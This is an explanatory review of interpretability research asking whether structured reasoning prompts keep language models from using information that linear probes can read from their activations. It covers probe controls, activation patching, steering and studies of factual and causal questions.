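# Do structured reasoning prompts stop language models from using what they internally represent?

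## What it means for a model to hold information and not use it

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it computes long lists of numbers from all the text so far and uses the last list to choose what comes next. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, can train a small classifier on these numbers. The classifier sometimes recovers the correct answer when the model's own reply is wrong.

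That finding raises the question of whether scaffolds stop models from using what they internally represent. A *scaffold* is a prompt or procedure that prescribes how the model must proceed towards a goal, for instance through named steps, a required form of logic or a fixed output format. *Free-form reasoning* is reasoning text that the model writes with no prescribed steps or format. Every major model that Jo tested in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) advised someone to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The fact that the car has to get there too may be missing from a model's computation, or it may be present and have no effect on the reply. No established research field is devoted to the question about scaffolds. The evidence comes from work on factual errors, output formats, written reasoning and a few other topics, and most of the researchers set out to test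 something else.

### From a prompt to the next token

A transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the work of one layer as

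$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both parts add to the vector instead of replacing it, so information computed in an early layer can remain in the vector through later layers, whether or not those layers use it. The vectors at all layers and tokens are the model's *activations*, also called hidden states.

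After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities, selects a token, adds it to the input, and runs again. Every word in the input therefore feeds into the activations at all later positions. This applies to both a scaffold's instructions and a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer.

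### Reading activations with a probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. Suppose the property is whether an answer is correct. The researcher runs the model on many labelled items, saves the activation vector $h$ from one layer and one token position for each, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ in the logistic formula

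$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p is close to 1 for items labelled correct and close to 0 for the others. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it each $h$ lies. The probe's accuracy should be measured on held-out items, which were not used in fitting. For example, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted their probes on 90 percent of a set of yes/no questions and held out the other 10 percent.

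*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that, when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, puts high probability on "yes", while a probe on its activations classifies "no" as the more likely answer. The *probe-output gap* is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers on the same items. On a set of science questions, GPT-J answered 84.1 percent correctly and the probe 88.6 percent, a gap of 4.5 points. On a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, the figures were 50.4 and 71.0 percent, a gap of 20.6 points.

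Not all of the probe's advantage is knowledge the model held and did not use, because the probe learned from a training set of labelled examples and the model answered each question without any. When Liu and colleagues trained a second model, GPT-2 XL, on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat a probe on the version without this training by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the crowdworkers' claims, but lost by 1.7 on a third dataset. They also found that most disagreements fell on items where the probe or the model was unsure. Cases in which both were confident and the probe was right appeared in significant numbers only among the crowdworkers' claims. These models are old and weak, but the method gives the probe labelled examples that the model doesn't get, whatever the model's age.

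### Why an accurate probe does not show use

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces the basic difficulty to the method's two-stage design. Researchers train the model on its own task, then separately train the probe to predict a property from the stored activations. The second stage does not involve the model's task, so a high probe score shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not that the model's later layers use it.

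A probe may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that predict a word's part of speech. For their *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could score well only by memorising the tags. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, while a probe with one nonlinear hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone, but the nonlinear one learned random tags almost as well as parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores *selectivity* (26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one), and it is a large part of the case for keeping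 probes linear.

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probe ran on a randomised model, so the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe. Researchers now tailor the shuffling to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict success or failure from hidden states along a chain of thought, and a probe could score well just by detecting each state's position in the chain. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance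 and 1 is perfect). The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone does not explain their performance.

A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the property. The usual remedy is to use matched pairs of prompts that differ in the property and as little else as possible. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs the question of whether one thing causes another with the same question reversed, so that the topic and vocabulary don't reveal the answer. Lampinen and colleagues show how a probe can fail without this kind of control. They fitted a probe for factual correctness on ordinary questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly. Within a few exchanges, the probe was scoring false answers as factual and true ones as not. They suggest, plausibly, that the probe had learned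 to detect which answer was appropriate in the context, which is the true answer only when the model hasn't been asked for false ones.

Finally, a model may hold information that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still predicted tense from one of these models' representations with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a counterpart trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the models started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

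### Testing for use by changing the activations

To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and watch the output. The crudest way is to delete it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. The researchers fitted a linear probe to read a property from BERT's final layer, removed the direction the probe had found, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Probes could tell where phrases begin with 85.1 percent accuracy, but erasing this information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Probes could identify a word's part of speech with 92.3 percent accuracy, and erasing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Removing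 the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7 percent. BERT's word predictions therefore depended on part of speech but not on where phrases begin, although probes could easily read both from the final layer.

Many studies delete only the single direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with a vector that stores the same fact $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and a probe that reads the first copy. If that copy is deleted, the probe fails, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if it relies on the first copy and stays the same if it relies on the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs $y$. In Jiang's tests on small models that track simple sequences, refitted probes recovered their accuracy in every case. Erasing the information thoroughly then removed 71 and 89 percent of two pretrained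 models' accuracy on the task, while random deletions of the same size removed under 3 percent. Some of those representations had seemed unused when only the single direction was deleted. Finding that removing a direction changed nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the information, unless someone refitted the probe.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried landmark information that the model used. Repeating this across layers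 and positions shows where the information matters. Patching from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to test whether it changes behaviour:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ may be a probe's weight vector or the average difference between activations from two kinds of prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A change in the answer shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that two effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the corresponding natural runs, and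 that they had very little effect when scaled down to natural size.

Even when a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour, the probe may rely mostly on features the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed such a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features. Only about 12 percent of the features weighted most heavily in the probe were also among those to which the model's true/false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent.

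All of these methods are better at showing that a model uses information than at showing that it doesn't. An intervention that changes the answer is evidence of use, but one that changes nothing is inconclusive, because it may have missed a second copy of the information or another component may have compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that become active only when researchers disable the heads that normally do the job. This makes the case against scaffolds harder to establish, because it depends on showing that models don't use the information.

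### Three claims and a rival explanation

The claim that a structured reasoning prompt stops a model from using what it internally represents consists of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- The information is present. This takes a probe that does well on held-out items from the scaffolded runs themselves, with controls for memorisation and for correlated features.
- The output does not use it. Wrong answers on items that the probe gets right are a start. An intervention has to do the rest.
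- The scaffold is the reason. This takes the same model on the same items with and without the scaffold, with probe and output measured both times. A gap found under a scaffold alone may have been just as wide without it.

Part of the dispute is about what "represents" means. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion, proposed by Harding in 2023, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task. By that standard, "represented but not used" is a contradiction. Most probing studies mean something weaker, that a probe can recover the information, and the question about structured reasoning prompts only makes sense with this weaker meaning.

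The main rival explanation is that the scaffold changes or erases the representation, so the model no longer holds the correct information its output seems to ignore. This is possible with any scaffold, because a scaffold is extra context and activations depend on all earlier context. After the "opposite day" result, Lampinen and colleagues refitted their probe so that it held up under that instruction, then replayed whole conversations to the model. The probe's readings stayed roughly stable for general science questions but reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. They did not study scaffolds, but they showed that context can reverse a probe's readings.

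A probe that gets 10 percent of yes/no questions right is still detecting the information, but with the sign flipped. A probe fitted on unscaffolded runs can therefore fail under the scaffold merely because the information has moved, so it matters whether researchers reused that probe or fitted a new one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which a probe at layer 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B classified statements as true or false with 94 percent accuracy, but in later layers the information was either gone or no longer linearly separable. A probe at a middle layer can thus succeed even if the information never reaches the end of the network in readable form.

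### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A model answers 100 yes/no questions three times: once with free-form reasoning, once under Scaffold A and once under Scaffold B. Researchers fit a separate probe for each condition, at the same layer, and test each probe on the same 100 held-out questions.

| Condition (invented data) | Probe correct | Output correct | Probe-output gap |
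|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Scaffold A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Scaffold B | 58 | 60 | −2 |

Both scaffolds reduce the model's correct answers from 85 to 60, but the probe results suggest different causes. Under Scaffold A, the correct answer is as readable as before, and the probe is right on at least 30 questions that the model gets wrong. The gap between the probe's score and the model's grows from 5 to 30, which suggests non-use. Under Scaffold B, the probe's score falls along with the model's, to not far above the 50 expected from guessing, and the gap goes from 5 to −2, which suggests loss.

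The evidence in the table is only suggestive, because the probe under Scaffold A might be reading a correlate of the right answer, and the information under Scaffold B might survive at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Patching could help to decide. Researchers would copy the activation component along the free-form probe's direction from the free-form runs into the scaffolded ones. If the information is present under A but missing under B, the patch should change little under A and improve answers under B, provided the later layers still respond to that direction.

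### Not used and not stated

Non-use is easy to confuse with a different mismatch, in which information determines the answer but the written reasoning leaves it out. Researchers discuss this as a question of *faithfulness*, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Most studies of unfaithful reasoning concern information that the model used but did not state.

Shih and colleagues engineered a clear case in which the text showed one state while the model computed from another. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Then they altered the model's internal activations at one written state and left the text unchanged. On test items where the original and altered states lead to different next steps, the model continued from the altered state 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent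 in another. Comparable edits in random directions had that effect about 2 percent of the time.

Written reasoning that never mentions a piece of information can come from a model that doesn't use it or from one that uses it without saying so. The omission is therefore no evidence that the model didn't use the information. For example, an output format with no field for some consideration would keep it out of the text whether or not it shaped the answer. An intervention can distinguish the two cases, because changing the information should change the answer if the model uses it and not otherwise.

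## Factual questions: the right answer encoded, a wrong one given

A probe can be more accurate than a language model's own answers to plain factual questions, even when the prompt has no named steps or required format. Any argument that structured prompts stop models from using what they represent therefore has to account for the gap that exists without those prompts.

### Error signals at the answer tokens

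In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four open models answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether each answer was correct. Earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the answer or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues probed the *exact answer tokens*, the words that decide whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 at the last generated token to 0.85 on trivia questions, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics problems. The best detector that used only the model's output probabilities reached 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics.

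Activations might show that "Hartford" is doubtful without favouring any alternative, so detecting an error does not establish that the model encodes the right answer. The researchers therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one that the probe scored highest. This changed little where the model was already mostly right, but the gains reached 30 to 40 points in some other categories, including questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one at least once. On those questions, the activations favoured an answer that the model's own sampling did not. This supports the claim that the information is present. It also provides the first half of the case for non-use, which is that the model answers wrongly on items that the probe gets right. The study did not vary scaffolds, so it provides no evidence about their effect.

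A probe trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on another, but rarely higher than the output probabilities alone. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

### Right answers that a model never generates

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a measurement. Take a question $q$, and let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one right answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. For any method $S$ of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

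$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

An *external* score may use only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score. The external scores in the study were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe.

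The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. No person or thing in the probe's training questions or answers appeared in the test set, so the probe could not learn the tested facts from its labels. The probe gave a higher $K$ than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 percent: 14 percent for Llama, 48 percent for Mistral and 57 percent for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, the gap was 12.5 percent.

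One of their examples is the question "Which company produces the Volvo B58?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
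| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but it scores all six below 0.5. A researcher who used 0.5 as the cutoff between true and false would have rejected every answer. "Knowledge" in this study means a correct ranking, which is a weaker standard than a high probe score for the correct answers.

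For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the true answer by hand, and in 9 percent of questions the probe scored it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never generated it. The figure fell to 7.2 percent when they also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1 percent. The result is harder to dismiss because the probe's correct training examples were the model's own top answers and its incorrect ones came from random sampling. A probe that had only learned to detect likely answers would have ranked a never-generated one near the bottom.

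Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3 percent, so the probe missed nearly half of the questions for which a right answer had been sampled. Its accuracy was 32.0 percent when the true answer was added to the lists that lacked it. The study is still the best evidence in this area that a model can encode a fact that it almost never expresses in ordinary generation. It supports the claims that the right answer is present and that the model doesn't use it, but it includes no intervention to confirm the second. It used one short prompt for every question, so it doesn't test the third claim, about scaffolds.

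### Multiple choice and the KAPPA intervention

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) did intervene, in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They fitted two linear probes to the model's activations at the last token of each question. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a small subspace of the activation space. An activation's coordinates in the *knowledge subspace* are the knowledge probe's scores for the options, and its coordinates in the *prediction subspace* are the prediction probe's scores. The two sets of coordinates line up where the model's choices track the correct answers and diverge where the gap between knowledge and prediction is large.

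Their method, KAPPA, edits the activation $h$ so that the prediction coordinates match the knowledge coordinates. Leaving out the constant terms, the edit is

$$h' = h + W_{\text{pred}}\left(W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}}\right)^{-1}\left(W_{\text{know}}^\top h - W_{\text{pred}}^\top h\right)$$

where the columns of each $W$ are the weight vectors of one probe. The last bracket is the difference between the two sets of option scores. The factor in front of it turns that difference into the smallest change to $h$ that removes it. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best of three KAPPA settings (edits at one, three or six layers).

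| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe | Model with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about religion) | 67.6 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (algorithmic reasoning) | 45.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

On benchmarks of academic knowledge, the probe beat Llama by only 0.2 points on school science questions and matched it on biomedical ones. The large gaps come from tests where a tempting answer is wrong. In BBQ, the correct option is often that the question can't be settled, and Park and colleagues suggest that models prefer a definite answer. But a probe trained on BBQ questions can learn how often that option is correct, so some of the 29-point gap may come from what the probe learned about the test. The weak transfer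 between benchmarks fits this explanation, although subspaces from TruthfulQA raised agreement between model and probe on the age questions by 5.7 points.

KAPPA shows that the prediction subspace controls the model's choice. It is weaker evidence that the model had worked out the right answer and failed to use it. The edit writes the probe's answer into the directions that determine the output, and writing in good answers from any source would raise accuracy. The study therefore supports the claim that the model encodes the right answer on a few benchmarks, and partly supports the claim that the model doesn't use it. The next section covers the same kind of gap on yes/no questions about causes.

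One comparison in the study concerns format. Qwen2.5 7B scored 47.8 percent on GSM8K when it had to pick an option straight away, and 91.6 percent when it answered the benchmark's questions in free text. The two versions were graded differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The knowledge probe reached 50.3 percent in the multiple-choice version, so before the model wrote anything, most of the answers it could reach in free text were not linearly readable from its activations. This resembles Scaffold B in the invented example, where accuracy is low and the probe finds little that the output misses. The multiple-choice format probably kept the model from computing the answer, rather than from using an answer it had already computed.

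### How much is calibration?

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to *calibration*, the match between a predictor's confidence and how often it is right. The probe on GPT-J was well calibrated on all three of their datasets, while the model's own answers were reasonably calibrated on science questions and poorly calibrated on the other two. In many disagreements, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure. In others, each did better on different questions. A weighted average of the two got 90.5 percent of the science questions right, 1.9 percentage points more than the probe alone, so the model's output also reflected information that the probe missed.

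Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, take the objection further with newer models. They asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. That difference was larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, on average 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to no. Moving that threshold, which the researchers fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

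In that case the information reached the output scores, but the model lost it at the final comparison. Villuri and colleagues also tested the more common design, in which a model writes its answer freely and a probe predicts whether the answer is correct. For Qwen3-4B, ten surface features such as length and completeness predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, while probes reached 0.818. Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with output probabilities, so their study and others with that design could not rule out that the probes relied on such features. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) discusses a related finding, that predictors trained on models' past answers do about as well as probes on a model's own activations.

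The threshold explanation doesn't apply to *Inside-Out*, because adding the same offset to every candidate's score leaves the ranking, and so $K$, unchanged. Its probe also beat the probability of "True", a signal much like the yes/no scores. Villuri and colleagues worked with artificial logic problems on models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their result is more a reason for caution about other probing studies than a correction to *Inside-Out*. A study that reports a gap under some scaffold should at least check whether moving a threshold would close it.

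### Recall or truth?

Another objection to the probe results is that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the result is true, as Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together may say that Obama was born in Chicago, through an internal process close to the one that produces correct statements about him. A different process produces an invented birthplace for someone the model has barely encountered.

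To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention from the tokens that name the subject and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. If the shift exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error an *associated hallucination* (a hallucination is a fluent but false statement), and otherwise an *unassociated* one. They then trained probes to tell each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability of the answer was no better than chance at detecting associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.46 for Mistral.

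Unassociated errors were about five times as common in Llama's answers, so a probe tested on a mixture can seem to detect truth when it mostly detects unfamiliar subjects. It is weakest on the errors that matter most here, false answers that the model gives confidently about subjects it has plenty of information on. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so some signal of truth may remain.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that probes rely on different information for different items. When they blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to everything after them, the probe's output changed for some items and hardly changed for others. In the second group, the output also stayed much the same when they gave the model only its own answer, without the question. This suggests that the probe relies on the answer text for those items,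 so its success on them is little evidence of whether the model holds the fact in question. These items more often involved obscure subjects, and the model answered them less accurately.

Both findings weaken the claim that a model encodes the right answer when that claim rests on a probe that sorts unrelated answers into true and false. They weaken the evidence in *Inside-Out* less, because all its candidates answer the same question, so the familiarity of the subject can't separate them. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the correct answers first despite a strong misleading association between "B58" and BMW.

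### What reasoning adds

None of the results so far compares direct answers with written reasoning while tracking the internal signals. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 80.8 to 91.6 percent, though its answer probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.76. The model made fewer mistakes but was more confident in those it made. Reasoning lowered the AUROC in 440 (57 percent) of 768 combinations of prompt, dataset, model, grading method and detector.

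In one example, a model was asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun and answered "during the summer" both with and without reasoning (the correct answer is early January). The detector flagged the direct answer strongly but the reasoned one only moderately. Performance fell most for detectors that ask the model how sure it is. When a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first, a prompt to work through sub-questions led it to cite "reliable sources", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Performance fell less for detectors that compare repeated answers.

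This result does not establish that reasoning hides what a model represents. The researchers left out detectors that need training, which excludes probes, so they did not measure the probe-output gap. The errors that remain after step-by-step reasoning are also likely to be the harder ones, which could lower the AUROC even if reasoning obscured nothing. The study supports none of the three claims directly, but it does show that reasoning changes internal signals, which is one more reason to refit probes for each type of prompt.

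It also compared plain step-by-step reasoning with least-to-most prompting, a scaffold that has the model break a question into simpler ones and solve them in order. When answers to one set of factual questions were graded by meaning, Llama's accuracy was 39.9 percent with direct answers, 77.4 percent with plain reasoning and 38.9 percent with the scaffold. When they were graded by matching text, the figures were 30.3, 36.6 and 37.0 percent. The scaffold scored far below plain reasoning under the first grading method but slightly above it under the second, so the comparison can't settle whether the scaffold did any harm.

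Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) give the main evidence that reasoning helps models use what they store in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off, so the stored facts are the same in both conditions. Most questions required a single fact and left nothing to derive. Even so, reasoning raised the share of questions that each model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly doubling it. This supports, without any probe, the claims that the models had stored the facts and that their direct answers had left them unused.

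Experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that reasoning helps through two mechanisms. In the first experiment, researchers replaced the reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on one set of questions to 26.2 percent, from 20.6 percent without reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation that additional tokens allow, regardless of their content. However, meaningless text never matched real reasoning over many attempts, and beyond a certain length, adding more made the results worse.

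The second mechanism depends on the content of the reasoning. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement from reasoning. For example, without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given a list of the earlier kings. False recollections lowered accuracy. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, 41.4 percent of final answers were right, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Some of that difference reflects harder questions, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

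*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the same reading. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded but could not give directly, and only 5 to 15 percent of facts they had not encoded. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that such models don't recall facts as well as they can by default, and that adding an instruction to think step by step, a minimal scaffold, can help. A stricter scaffold might have a different effect, for instance if it replaced the loose listing of related facts with fixed steps, but none of these studies tested one.

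The closest to a direct comparison comes from the small Qwen model that always said yes. When it answered immediately, it scored 50 percent, but a probe on its activations classified 89.8 percent of the conclusions correctly. When Villuri and colleagues let the same model reason at length, its accuracy rose to 90.2 percent. They did not probe it during those longer runs, so the reasoning may have produced new information as well as helping the model use what it already represented. Either way, the model's answers became about as accurate as the probe had been on the direct run, which is the opposite of what the third claim would predict if it applied to reasoning in general.

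## Causal questions answered yes or no

The answer format may affect how much of a model's information reaches its reply. Ding and Zhang tested this in *Causal Tongue-Tie* with yes/no questions about cause and effect. A probe beat the models' answers by about 50 points, but one of those models was right almost every time when it chose between two arrows instead of answering yes or no.

The questions come from CLadder, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published in 2023. A typical item states which things affect which and includes some probabilities and a yes/no question. In an example from *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), the probability of an alarm ringing is 42 percent for people who do not drink coffee and 66 percent for those who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing.

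Ding and Zhang used *anti-commonsense* items, whose stated evidence conflicts with everyday knowledge. Their example is a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. CLadder's own method contradicts everyday knowledge less directly, by replacing one variable with an unrelated one. In an example from Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs. With both methods, the right answer depends on the story rather than on what is true in the world.

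### The probe and the yes/no answers

Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe to distinguish each question about a cause and its effect from its reversed version. The probe used activations at the last token of the prompt and was trained only on commonsense items, such as smoking causing lung cancer. They then tested the frozen probe on 80 anti-commonsense items, where knowledge of real causes would not help.

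The nine instruction-tuned models were Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 on every model, while yes/no accuracy ranged from 0.350 to 0.525 and barely improved with size. Control probes trained on random labels averaged 0.64 to 0.69. The real probe still scored at least 0.919 at two layers that the researchers chose in advance, so the result does not depend on picking the layer where the probe scored best.

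However, the two accuracies probably come from different questions. Exactly half of the right answers are yes in the forward and reversed pairs, but 47.5 percent are in the set behind the yes/no figure, which suggests that this set consists of CLadder's original questions. Many of those require comparing or combining probabilities as well as knowing which way an arrow points, so a model can represent the arrow correctly and still fail to work out whether coffee makes the alarm more likely. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.500 on this set, but 0.688 when asked only whether the stated cause produced the effect.

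Ding and Zhang's figures could be explained by many of the models leaning towards one answer, which is simpler than their own explanation that the spoken answer "reverts to commonsense". If the story always required the opposite of the commonsense answer, a model that fell back on common sense would get nearly every anti-commonsense item wrong, not half of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered yes to all 80 items. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.537 on commonsense items, where story and common sense agree, and 0.500 on anti-commonsense ones. Yu and Zhou found the same tendency on questions about interventions whose variables were invented words. Qwen2.5-7B answered no to all of them, and Mistral-7B answered yes to 92 percent.

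Another weakness, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge, is that the probe's label partly coincides with the format of the question. A probe could, for example, detect whether the question names the two variables in the same order as the story. Ding and Zhang therefore base their claim about the probe on six controlled families of 24 items each, which separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, the probe and the plain yes/no answers were right on every item. The probe's best-controlled test therefore shows that the information is present in the models, but it shows no gap between what the probe detects and what the models answer.

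The signal the probe picks up also depends on how the questions are worded. When Ding and Zhang rephrased the questions in five ways and fitted a new probe for each, every probe scored at least 0.95. When they tested each probe on the other four wordings, average accuracy fell to 0.672, and some combinations were at chance. Transfer to CounterBench, another causal benchmark, depended on the layer. Accuracy on two sets of questions was 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24, but 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16.

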